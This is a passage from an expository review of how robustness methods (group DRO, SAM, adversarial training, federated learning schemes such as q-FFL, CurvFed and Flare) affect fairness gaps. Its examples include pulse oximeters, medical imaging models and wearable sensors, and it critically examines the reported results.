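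Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024), in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, studied the combined effect of skin pigmentation and perfusion, the flow of blood through the tissue under the sensor. In a laboratory, they lowered the oxygen levels of 146 healthy volunteers, 43 of them with dark skin, and compared readings from two hospital oximeters with 9,763 arterial blood measurements. They counted a missed diagnosis when the oximeter showed 92% to 96% but the true level was below 88%. When perfusion was low, this happened in 1.1% of cases for light skin, 8.2% for medium skin and 21.1% for dark skin.

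According to *Pulse Oximetry's Color Bias*, JournalFeed's digest of the study for doctors, miss rates were similar across skin tones when perfusion was higher. Miss rates also differed by device. With dark skin and low perfusion, the Masimo oximeter missed 30.2% of cases and the Nellcor missed 7.9%.

In *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry*, Sharma, Barker and colleagues (2024), all Masimo employees, reanalysed a laboratory study of newer sensors in 39 Black and 36 White volunteers and got a different result. At low perfusion, the oximeter read 0.19 points too high on average for Black volunteers and 0.91 too high for White ones, and it missed no cases. The researchers criticised the other team for testing discontinued devices and for placing one on the ear as well as the finger.

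The newer sensors may well be better, but Sharma and colleagues had little data on the disputed case of Black volunteers with both low perfusion and low oxygen. The original protocol warmed participants' arms or torsos, which would tend to improve blood flow, and only 624 of the 7,183 readings had low perfusion. A missed diagnosis requires true oxygen below 88%, and only 178 of the low-perfusion readings came from the twelve Black volunteers with oxygen below 90%.

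### What a test of one factor would have missed

Hung's figures show that a manufacturer could easily miss such a gap and reasonably conclude that the watch was fine. Comparing skin tones only at rest would have given errors of 2.3, 3.0 and 3.0 bpm, and comparing exercise intensities only on light-skinned volunteers would have given errors of 4.3, 4.8 and 3.5 bpm.

Averaging over either skin tone or exercise intensity would have revealed a problem but hidden how the two combine. Averaged over all skin tones, the error rises from 4.7 bpm at low intensity to 10.9 bpm at high intensity, which looks like a difficulty that all users share. Averaged over all exercise readings, the error is 4.2 bpm for light skin and 10.2 bpm for dark skin, which does not show that the difference is much larger during hard exercise. Here averaging only partly obscures the gap, whereas in the earlier two-by-two example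 it hid the gap completely.

Oximeter studies that vary only one factor have the same limitation. *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors* found that movement and low perfusion made all three devices less accurate, but it included too few people with dark skin to show whether the devices were less accurate for them. *Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone in Children (POSTer-Child)* (Starnes, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared skin tones among 320 children having heart procedures. One oximeter missed dangerously low oxygen in 7.1% of the children with the darkest skin and none of those with the lightest. The gap is clear, but the researchers did not break it down by perfusion, so we don't know whether better blood flow would have closed it.

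The measured gap between skin tones also depends on how common the difficult condition is. Suppose an oximeter has Gudelunas's miss rates for light and dark skin at low perfusion, and otherwise misses 1% of cases in both groups. In a clinic where 10% of cases involve low perfusion, it would miss 3.0% of cases in people with dark skin and 1.0% in people with light skin. In an intensive-care unit where 50% of cases involve low perfusion, the same device would miss 11.1% of cases in people with dark skin and 1.1% in people with light skin.

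## Does training for robustness narrow the gaps between groups?

If an oximeter worked as well at low perfusion as it does otherwise, the gap between skin tones in the two invented clinics would disappear. A developer might therefore hope to make a model fairer simply by making it more robust. Whether this works depends on where the gap comes from, since for any two groups

gap after a change = gap before it + (rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate).

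Robust training can reduce the difference in how much performance groups lose when conditions change, by protecting the group that loses more. But it may leave the gap that existed before the change unchanged, or even widen it. The results so far differ with the kind of change.

| Change | Training method | Effect on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A new hospital or clinic | Hiding signs of group membership; distorted or artificial training images | Often shrank, but a small gap in one place did not guarantee a small gap in the next |
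| New people in a different state of health | Keeping only what works for every person in the training data | Accuracy rose for everyone, but the gaps mostly stayed or grew |
| Noise, blur or snow in an image | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Groups' losses became more equal; the accuracy gap shrank in three tests and grew in one |
| Small deliberate changes that cause errors | Adversarial training | Gaps between kinds of object grew; a gap between the sexes grew less under attack but otherwise stayed |

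### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. They trained each network to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any abnormality. There was one network for each combination of these four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

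They counted errors that leave a sick patient untreated, either by missing a disease or by wrongly declaring the patient healthy. With ordinary training, the gap in error rates between the oldest and youngest adults reached 30 percentage points on some tasks and was about 20 points for enlarged hearts. Group DRO closed the enlarged-heart gap with little loss of AUROC, as did a method that trains the network to hide the patient's group. But fairer networks were worse in other ways. On the "no abnormality" task, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

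The networks that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap in the other collections. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so a developer who chose the fairest network in Boston would also have had one of the fairest for the other hospitals. But in five pairs the correlation was negative, so the fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more it was positive but below 0.5. Besides the Boston data, only the Californian collection records race, so the results for the eight pairs that involve race depend on a single new hospital.

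Yang and colleagues traced one new gap between the sexes to a larger rise in errors for women. A network trained on the Californian X-rays to identify patients without abnormalities wrongly declared women and men healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. Equalising the error rates in California could not have prevented this gap, because they were already almost equal.

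### Networks that reveal less about the patient

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each network had learned about patients' age, sex and race. They froze the network's internal features and trained a new final layer to predict the attribute from them. Networks whose features predicted the attribute more accurately tended to have larger gaps between groups. On the "no abnormality" task, the correlation for age was 0.82. This correlation doesn't prove that the networks used the information, since a feature can reveal someone's age without affecting the diagnosis.

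The measure can help a developer with data from one hospital choose a network for others. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, the networks that revealed the least about the patient's group had smaller gaps on average than those with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. A likely reason is that a network with no information about age cannot depend on the link between age and disease. A small gap at the original hospital can come from errors that happen to cancel out, and they may no longer cancel when that link changes.

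The reported p-value for this comparison, below 10⁻⁹³, overstates the certainty. The test cannot produce a value that small from 42 combinations, so the researchers apparently ran it on their 1,000 resamples. The average advantage may well be real, but many of the 42 combinations behind it share the same patients.

An earlier benchmark, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021), seems to conflict with these results. It compared ordinary training with seven methods meant to help models work at new hospitals, including group DRO, IRM and V-REx. Some experiments changed how common a condition was among men and women. None of the methods produced fairer models than ordinary training without reducing overall performance.

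The benchmark gave the algorithms hospital or region labels, while the Boston study gave them the patients' own groups. The datasets also differ, so the labels may not be the whole explanation. But this explanation fits the example of the imaginary detector P, where group DRO across devices had nothing to correct.

### When a correction does not travel

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* shows how a developer might find out why a model is no longer fair. Its main example is a model that names skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on patients from two US states and 12.86 points on patients from Colombia.

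The researchers drew a diagram of what causes what, in which age and sex affect the disease, and all three affect the photograph. They then tested each part in turn:

1. Do the two places have patients of different ages or sexes?
2. Among patients of the same age and sex, are some diseases more common in one place?
3. Among patients with the same age, sex and disease, do the photographs differ?

For the second and third questions, they weighted the patients so that both places had the same mix of everything earlier in the diagram. All three answers were yes. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 disease categories differed in frequency, and the photographs differed. An equalised-odds gap is guaranteed to stay the same only if the third answer is no. The test can miss small differences when samples are small, so a "no" would have been weaker evidence than a "yes".

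A second example shows that correcting a gap in some hospital units can widen it in others. Researchers trained a model on general and surgical units to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, then tested it on cardiac units at the same hospital. Before any correction, accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general and surgical units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units. When the researchers adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalised odds between age groups in the general and surgical units, the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points there but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. This was presumably because the correction helped patients aged 45 to 64, for whom the model was already more accurate in the cardiac units.

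### Distorted and artificial training images

Image-recognition networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and researchers do not fully understand how. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* rules out some simple explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. For mammograms, age and breast density together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a network that used the image.

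Some of the clues to a patient's race may come from the equipment. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had partly learned to recognise the hospital. If people of different races tend to go to different hospitals, traces of the equipment also give information about race. A network that didn't use those traces would work better with a new scanner and have less information about the patient's group. In that situation, the same change would serve both robustness to conditions and fairness between groups.

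A simple way to discourage such shortcuts is to distort the training images, which requires no information about patients' groups. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. Networks trained on the distorted images were worse at recognising race, age and sex. In disease detection, their differences in error rate shrank by 5% between races, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. These are relative changes, so a gap of 10 percentage points between races would become about 9.5. The reductions were larger for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (53% for age and 31% for sex), but the test set had only 243 scans.

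Distortion can also make a model less fair. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, found that combining standard distortions made a skin-disease model more accurate but widened its gap between the sexes, both on familiar data and at a new site. The effect may depend on what the distortions remove. Bending an X-ray may hide signs of age and sex, whereas altering a photograph of skin could also hide signs of disease, especially in the group with fewer training examples.

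Ktena and colleagues instead trained an image generator on the available images and added its output to the training data. The generator can produce images of a given disease in equal numbers for men and women, which weakens any link between sex and disease in the training data. For chest X-rays, however, they gave it only the diagnosis. At a new hospital, the average AUROC improved by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%, both in relative terms. The new hospital's data did not include race, but in the original hospital's data the gap between races shrank by 31.7%.

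They also applied the word "fairness" to hospitals. For slides of lymph-node tissue, they defined the fairness gap as the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of the three hospitals that supplied the training data, which stained their slides in similar ways. Adding generated slides and varying the colours reduced this gap by 20 percentage points. Here an experimental condition, the hospital, clearly takes the place of a sensitive attribute, but this result does not show whether patients of different races or ages benefited equally.

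### Stress detection before and after methadone

The hospital studies mostly varied the location, but in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) varied the people. They trained a stress detector for wristbands on healthy volunteers and tested it on people with opioid use disorder, whose bodies respond to stress differently. Some took part shortly after their daily dose of methadone and others before it. Stress predicts craving, so missing an episode of stress could matter a good deal.

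The HHISS method starts with IRM training, treating each person as an environment. It then finds which half of the network's connections matter most for each person, and keeps only those that matter for everyone. This is meant to stop the network from relying on patterns that most participants share but a few lack. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on stressful and calm periods, in per cent.

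| Training | Healthy volunteers | After the dose | Before the dose | Gap between after and before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| IRM | 79.4 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 2.8 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 7.2 |
| V-REx | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.3 | 8.8 |
| HHISS | 83.7 | 78.2 | 71.8 | 6.4 |

HHISS was the most accurate method in every group, but it improved accuracy more for people after their dose than before it, so the gap between these two groups nearly doubled. Xiao and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of their work. The gap between healthy volunteers and people waiting for their dose was 11.3 points with ordinary training and 11.9 with HHISS, and no method in the table reduced it. V-REx penalises uneven performance across the people in the training data, but it produced the largest gaps between groups outside that data.

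HHISS is still the better choice for the worst-served group, since it raised accuracy before the dose by 6.4 points. Ordinary training is preferable only if the gap is all that matters, because it is less accurate both before and after a dose. There were only 14 sessions before a dose and 15 after, so the change in the gap could easily be due to chance. The higher accuracy is more convincing because HHISS also did best on several other datasets.

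### Noise, snow and flat minima

A model may also have to cope with damaged data from familiar people and places, such as a blurred photograph. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that often helps. Imagine the loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the network's parameters. Training looks for a low point. At a sharp minimum, a small step in the wrong direction raises the loss a lot, while at a flat one it makes little difference. SAM looks for flat minima by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters w:

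minimise over w: max L(w + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

In practice, each training step has three parts:

1. Move the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Calculate, at that point, which way the loss falls.
3. Go back to the original parameters and take a normal training step in the direction just calculated.

A flat minimum may help with noisy images because changing an input has much the same effect as changing the parameters. In a single layer, w·(x + δ) equals (w + ε)·x for a suitable ε.

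In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked whether groups share this protection equally. They defined corrupted degradation disparity as the difference between how much accuracy two groups lose when images are corrupted. This corresponds to the bracketed term in the formula for the gap. Their method, also called FairSAM, gives each group the same total weight in training, regardless of size, and gives more weight within each group to examples with a sharp loss. It requires group labels for the training data.

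The table shows results from four of their tests, in percentage points. The first three use photographs of faces with artificial snow or noise, and the last uses corrupted chest X-rays.

| Task and groups | Disparity in losses: ordinary | SAM | FairSAM | Accuracy gap on corrupted images: ordinary | SAM | FairSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nose, by age | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 11.9 |
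| Blond hair, by sex | 10.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Sex, by age | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Fluid around the lungs, by sex | 15.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 0.3 |

Plain SAM made the losses more equal in all four tests, although it takes no account of groups. On the X-rays it did about as well as FairSAM. Dai and colleagues present SAM as a method that leaves unfairness in place. That is true of the first test but understates how much SAM helped in the other three.

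The third test shows why equal losses aren't enough. With FairSAM, noise reduced both groups' accuracy by almost the same amount, but the accuracy gap on noisy images nearly doubled, from 6.0 to 11.7 points. FairSAM had raised accuracy on clean images more for the group that was already ahead, so the gap was 12.4 points before any noise was added. Both groups were still more accurate on noisy images than with ordinary training, by 12.5 points for the group ahead and 6.8 for the other. In the first test, part of the improvement came from levelling down. FairSAM raised the worse-served group's accuracy on snowy images by 6.7 points and lowered the other group's by 2.8.

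Another weakness of the measure is that it uses the absolute size of each group's change, so it counts a rise in accuracy as degradation. If noise raised one group's accuracy by 3 points and lowered another's by 3, the disparity would be zero. Something similar happened with one competing method in the hair-colour test, where the better-served group's accuracy rose by 2.8 points under noise. The smallest differences in the table also mean little. Dai and colleagues omit standard deviations because they were "usually below 0.1%", but in another of their experiments, accuracy on noisy faces varied by about 3 points.

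### Groups near the decision boundary

The same disturbance can lower accuracy more for groups whose data lie nearer the decision boundary, the line that separates one prediction from the other. Suppose a fall detector raises an alarm whenever acceleration exceeds 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity). If younger people's falls peak at 6 g and older people's at 3.5 g, it detects every fall. But if a loose strap takes 1 g off each reading, the older people's falls register as 2.5 g and are all missed, while the younger people's register as 5 g and are all detected. A test of accuracy under ideal conditions would not have shown this difference.

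*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) calls such a difference robustness bias. In a neural network, the boundary is too complicated for anyone to calculate the distance exactly, so the paper estimates it in two ways. One searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. The other adds random noise to the input and checks how reliably the prediction stays the same. Using these estimates, the researchers found unequal robustness in many leading models trained on common datasets.

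Inputs changed on purpose to cause errors are called adversarial examples. The changes can be too small for people to notice. Adversarial training defends against them by finding a harmful change δ for each training example and training the model on the altered version:

minimise the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Training for robustness does not necessarily push the boundary away from every group, because the boundary between two similar kinds of example has little room to move, and pushing it away from one brings it closer to the other. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives error rates in per cent.

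| Training | Images | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All classes | about 7 | 100 |
| Adversarial | All classes | 15.5 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial | Cars | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial | Cats | 32.8 | 82.4 |

Under attack, the model with ordinary training had no gap between the classes, but only because it got every image wrong. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for both classes, but much more for cars, which created a gap of 48 points. Without an attack, accuracy on cats was clearly lower than with ordinary training. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found such differences even when every class had the same number of training images, so collecting more cat images would not necessarily help. *GF-Score* (2026) lists seven methods that try to even out robustness between classes, for example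 by giving weaker classes more weight or adjusting the strength of the attack.

These classes are kinds of object, not groups of people, but gaps between them can still be dangerous. Benz and colleagues point out that an attacker could concentrate on the most vulnerable class, which in a self-driving car might be "human". *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that methods for reducing unfairness can in turn reduce robustness, by bringing examples closer to the decision boundary, where they are easier to attack.

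Adversarial changes to the training data can sometimes help a minority group. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analysed a model with two features, one that always matches the label and one that usually does. The second is like the background in Waterbirds, and the minority consists of examples where it misleads. Whether the changes help depends partly on which feature separates the classes more widely. Suppose the classes lie 2 units either side of zero on the reliable feature and 1 unit on the misleading one. An attack that moves each half a unit towards zero leaves 1.5 and 0.5, so the reliable feature goes from twice as strong as the misleading one to three times as strong. If the distances were swapped, the attack would favour the misleading feature.

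In one analysis, adversarial training with attacks that separately limit the change to each input value improved accuracy on a balanced test when the misleading feature was only moderately tied to the label. When the tie was very strong, this training helped only if the reliable feature was easy to learn. These results explain how adversarial training could help some groups and harm others, but they come from linear classifiers and artificial data, so they don't predict its effects in a hospital.

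### A budget for unfairness

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested adversarial training on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models used census records of 45,222 people, without sex as an input, and the attack changed only six numerical entries, such as age and working hours. They also trained a version with a fairness budget, which limits the squared difference between the average probabilities predicted for men and women. A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points during training.

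The table shows results for the simpler of their two models. The parity gap is men's rate of high-income predictions minus women's, and the opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually had high incomes. Accuracy is balanced accuracy in per cent, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Parity gap without an attack | Parity gap under attack | Opportunity gap without an attack |
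|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Adversarial | 71.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Adversarial with budget | 67.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |

The attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points with ordinary training and by 0.7 points with adversarial training, a reduction of about 86%. For the other model, a small neural network, the reduction was about 90%. Robust training therefore made the bracket in the formula much smaller, but it hardly changed the gap that existed before the attack.

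The opportunity gap was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training for both models, with and without an attack. There were only three runs, and most of these differences are within the variation between runs. But Rivas and Frank cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and Rivas, using the same census data, in which adversarial training also increased a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds.

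The budget halved the parity gap, mostly by levelling down. In the simpler model, the share of men predicted to have high incomes fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by only about 1 point. The detection rate for people who really had high incomes fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women, which reversed the opportunity gap. With the strictest budget, the parity gap under attack fell to 0.25 points, but the model detected high-earning women 19.9 points more often than high-earning men. Its accuracy under attack was 59.0%, below the unprotected model's 64.1%.

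## Can a system be fair across devices and users without knowing who they are?

Rivas and Frank's fairness budget works only if the developer knows each person's sex. Developers of models for phones and wearables often don't know it, and in federated learning they don't see the training data either, because it stays on users' devices. They can still have each device report how well the model works there. Many researchers have therefore defined fairness in federated learning as even performance across clients, which are the devices or organisations (such as hospitals) that take part in training.

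### How federated learning works

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. The clients send back their updated models, but not their data.
4. The server averages these into a new shared model.

This approximately minimises Σ pₖFₖ, where Fₖ is the average loss on client k's data and pₖ is usually the client's share of all the data. It is ordinary training with clients as the environments, so clients with little data have little influence.

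The mix of clients in training may also differ from the mix in use. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, point out that a phone's chance of taking part in training depends on whether it is charging or online. In their example, a model is trained mainly on expensive phones, where 70% of users are software engineers or other technical people, but most phones in use are cheaper, and only 5% of their users are technical.

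In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) compare devices instead of demographic groups, partly because the devices may not divide neatly by protected attributes and partly because the researchers think of the shared model as a resource that should serve every user, like the capacity of a wireless network. They call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across devices, measured mainly by the variance. They don't require identical accuracy, because some devices' data are harder to predict. To avoid levelling down, they also try to keep the average accuracy about the same.

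### Two early objectives

Mohri and colleagues proposed agnostic federated learning, which minimises the loss under the worst possible mixture of clients. If any mixture is allowed, this worst-case loss equals the highest loss of any single client, by the same identity that links group DRO to changes in the mix of groups.

A small example from their proof shows how the method can make predictions worse for one client. Client A's outcome is always 1, while client B's is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the inputs don't help to predict it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both clients predicts outcome 1 with 75% probability, and its average loss is 0.29 for A and 0.84 for B. The agnostic model predicts 50%, and both losses are 0.69. This lowers the loss for B, the worse-served client,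 but raises A's by much more.

The guarantee also weakens when clients have few examples. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that a single device typically has only a few hundred, so it protects collections of clients rather than individual ones. Someone then has to choose the collections, which brings back the problem of deciding which groups matter. Later work, such as *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026), still uses the idea of an unknown mixture.

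Li and colleagues wanted something less strict than protecting only the worst client. Their q-fair federated learning minimises

Σ pₖFₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1),

where the developer chooses q. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, is Σ pₖFₖ^q∇Fₖ. Each client's usual gradient therefore has an extra weight of Fₖ^q. Suppose two clients have the same amount of data and losses of 0.2 and 0.8.

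| q | Weight of the client with loss 0.2 | Weight of the client with loss 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1:1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1:4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1:16 |

With q = 0 this is the standard objective. As q grows, the worst client dominates and the method approaches the agnostic one.

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent with the standard objective and with a tuned value of q.

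| Data | Average: standard | q-fair | Worst tenth of devices: standard | q-fair | Best tenth: standard | q-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 80.8 | 79.0 | 18.8 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3 | 87.7 | 43.0 | 69.9 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| Tweets | 65.1 | 66.5 | 15.9 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shakespeare | 51.1 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 42.1 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Performance improved on the worst-served devices in every test, while average performance fell little or not at all. But the largest improvement was in a network of sensors that classify vehicles, where the clients are not people.

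Another test shows that the worst-served client may not be a disadvantaged one. The model predicted income from census records, with one client holding the records of people with doctorates and the other holding everyone else's. It was less accurate for people with doctorates, so both methods raised accuracy for that group, from 69.9% to 73.0% with the agnostic method and up to 74.4% with the q-fair one. Accuracy for everyone else fell by about a percentage point.

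### Even clients, uneven groups

Neither objective guarantees fairness between the people who share a client. If every client is a household of one man and one woman, a model can work equally well in every household and still make more errors for the women, much as the imaginary detector P failed older people equally on both devices.

The problem is smaller when each client is one person. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, it would also be equally accurate for men and women on average. But the men's errors could be false alarms and the women's missed falls, so equal accuracy would not guarantee equalised odds.

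*FedFACT* (2025) distinguishes global fairness, which compares groups across all the data, from local fairness, which compares them within each client. A model could serve men and women equally well at each of two hospitals but work worse at one of them. If women are more likely than men to go to that hospital, the model is locally fair but globally unfair. Improving both kinds of fairness can lower accuracy.

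### CurvFed

*CurvFed* (Sharma, Roy and Salekin, 2024) also states that uniform performance across clients does not ensure equitable treatment of the groups within them. It aims to narrow the gaps between groups without knowing what the groups are. It lists sensor placement, sex and age among the possible sources of bias, and notes that building materials can affect systems that detect activity from Wi-Fi signals. The method therefore treats conditions and sensitive attributes the same way.

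CurvFed relies on the sharpness of the loss, which sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also tries to reduce. Earlier research found that groups with a sharper loss tend to get worse results. To estimate sharpness, CurvFed calculates the gradient g of the loss for each example, then finds the direction v, of length one, in which the average of (v·g)² is largest. That largest average, written λ, is the top eigenvalue of a matrix called the Fisher information matrix. Each round of training has five steps:

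1. The server sends the shared model to the clients.
2. Each client trains it with SAM on part of its data, minimising α × loss + (1 − α) × a penalty based on λ. The penalty uses only examples that the model classifies correctly.
3. The client measures the loss and λ on the rest of its data, and sends these two numbers back with the model.
4. The server averages the models, giving more weight to those with a low loss and a low λ.
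5. After the first fifth of the rounds, the server also keeps a running average of the shared models from different rounds, which tends to produce a flatter minimum.

The fourth step gives less weight to clients with a high loss, the opposite of q-fair learning. If two clients have equal sharpness and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, CurvFed's formula gives the first about 1.6 times the weight of the second. The step is meant to limit the influence of clients whose training went badly. But a client may also have a high loss because its user's body or surroundings are unusual, and that user then has less influence on the shared model.

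Sharma and colleagues argue that reducing λ for a client's whole dataset also reduces it for the sharpest group in that dataset. This argument is weak for small groups, because the overall λ is at most the average of the groups' values, weighted by their size. If a tenth of the data has a λ of 10 and the rest has a λ of 1, the overall λ is at most 1.9. A client can therefore look fairly flat overall even when a small group within it is sharp.

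The experiments are more encouraging. In the table, F1 is in per cent and the gap is the difference in detection rates between the two groups, in percentage points. (The abstract mentions three datasets, but the results cover four.)

| Task | Groups | F1: federated averaging | F1: CurvFed | Gap: federated averaging | Gap: CurvFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures from Wi-Fi | Sex | 86.2 | 80.6 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
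| Gestures from Wi-Fi | Sensor orientation | 86.2 | 80.6 | 50.6 | 39.5 |
| Stress from a wristband | Sex | 76.7 | 78.9 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Stress from a wristband | Hand | 76.7 | 78.9 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| Activity from motion sensors | Sex | 85.2 | 89.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Children's speech sounds | Sex | 77.7 | 76.4 | 16.2 | 10.6 |

CurvFed narrowed all six gaps, including those for sensor orientation and the hand people wore the wristband on. None of the tests compared buildings. Most of the gaps are still very large, and on the Wi-Fi data F1 fell by almost six points. The results don't include each group's detection rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from levelling down. The largest dataset has only 76 participants.

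When each client was a single person, as with most phones and wristbands, CurvFed again narrowed the gap between the sexes on all four datasets. But its F1 was 0.6 to 5.0 points lower than federated averaging's on all four.

Like many methods that train without group labels, CurvFed still needs them after training. Its evaluation uses them to measure the gap in equality of opportunity between groups, and α was chosen partly by a score that combines this gap with accuracy.

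Sharma and colleagues also ran CurvFed on the stress-detection task using six real devices (two Pixel 6 phones, a Raspberry Pi, a Jetson Nano and two desktop computers), which together acted as 50 clients. Average training time per client rose from 0.12–0.30 seconds to 0.26–0.77 seconds, while memory use hardly changed. A cheap device can therefore run the method, at least for a small model. The stress-detection model required only 0.042 megabytes of communication per round, compared with 34 megabytes for the Wi-Fi model, so the test provides little evidence about whether weak devices could train larger models.

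### Flare and the rule against harm

Flare, the method in *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI*, tries to prevent levelling down with a rule that no subgroup should do worse than it did under a baseline model. Two of the researchers behind CurvFed co-wrote the paper with its lead author, Shaily Roy, who also worked on CurvFed. Unlike CurvFed, Flare trains on data collected in one place. It has three stages:

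1. Train a model with a penalty on sharpness.
2. Sort the examples into clusters by the model's internal features, its loss and its sharpness on each example.
3. Make a copy of the model for each cluster and train it further, with a penalty whenever its loss exceeds the original model's.

If the original model's loss on an example is 0.5 and the new model's is 0.6, the penalty is proportional to 0.1, but there is no penalty if the new loss is 0.4. During the third stage, Flare also periodically averages the copies, and it uses the average for a cluster only if this improves the cluster's F1 on validation data.

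The rule protects clusters of examples, not named groups of people, and a penalty discourages harm without ruling it out. The researchers therefore checked named groups afterwards in three datasets, covering 11 people with diabetes, 85 medical interns and 76 people in a study of stress. Average F1 per person rose from 61.8% to 73.3% for predicting high blood sugar, from 57.4% to 62.6% for predicting the interns' mood, and from 86.9% to 88.9% for detecting stress. No named group did worse than under the baseline, a separate, ordinary model.

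The table shows F1 in per cent for four of these groups. Adversarial reweighting is a competing method that also uses no group labels and gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong.

| Group | Baseline | Adversarial reweighting | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the 530G insulin pump | 67.8 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| People with the 630G insulin pump | 39.4 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| White interns | 61.0 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
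| Black interns | 50.9 | 57.9 | 50.9 |

Flare almost closed the gap in scores between people with different pumps, even though it was trained without pump labels. But we cannot tell whether the pump caused the gap, because the people with the 630G pump are almost certainly the same people as those aged 20 to 40. The two groups have identical scores for all six methods in the study.

The results for interns show that avoiding harm is not enough for fairness. Black interns gained nothing from Flare, while White interns gained over three points, so the gap between them grew from 10.1 points to 13.5. With adversarial reweighting, it shrank to 6.2. (One of the paper's tables lists the smallest gain for any ethnic group as 5.2 points, but the results for individual groups show it was zero.) Some of the groups must be very small, so chance could explain part of these differences. Flare's first stage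 also keeps the version that performs best on the test participants, so its results may be better than they would be on new people.

### Personalised models

A shared model is a compromise between its users. Personalisation reduces this compromise by training the model further on one user's data. In the example of clients A and B, separate models would reduce A's loss to zero and leave B's at 0.69, which is better for A than either shared model and no worse for B than the agnostic one. A personal model can also adjust to one wearer's gait, wrist and strap together, without anyone recording her age or sex.

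Personalisation needs enough data from each user, which may never be available for some tasks. Real falls are so rare that one person would need almost three years, on average, to record one. A personalised fall detector could learn a user's ordinary movements, which might reduce false alarms, but it would learn almost nothing about how that user falls.

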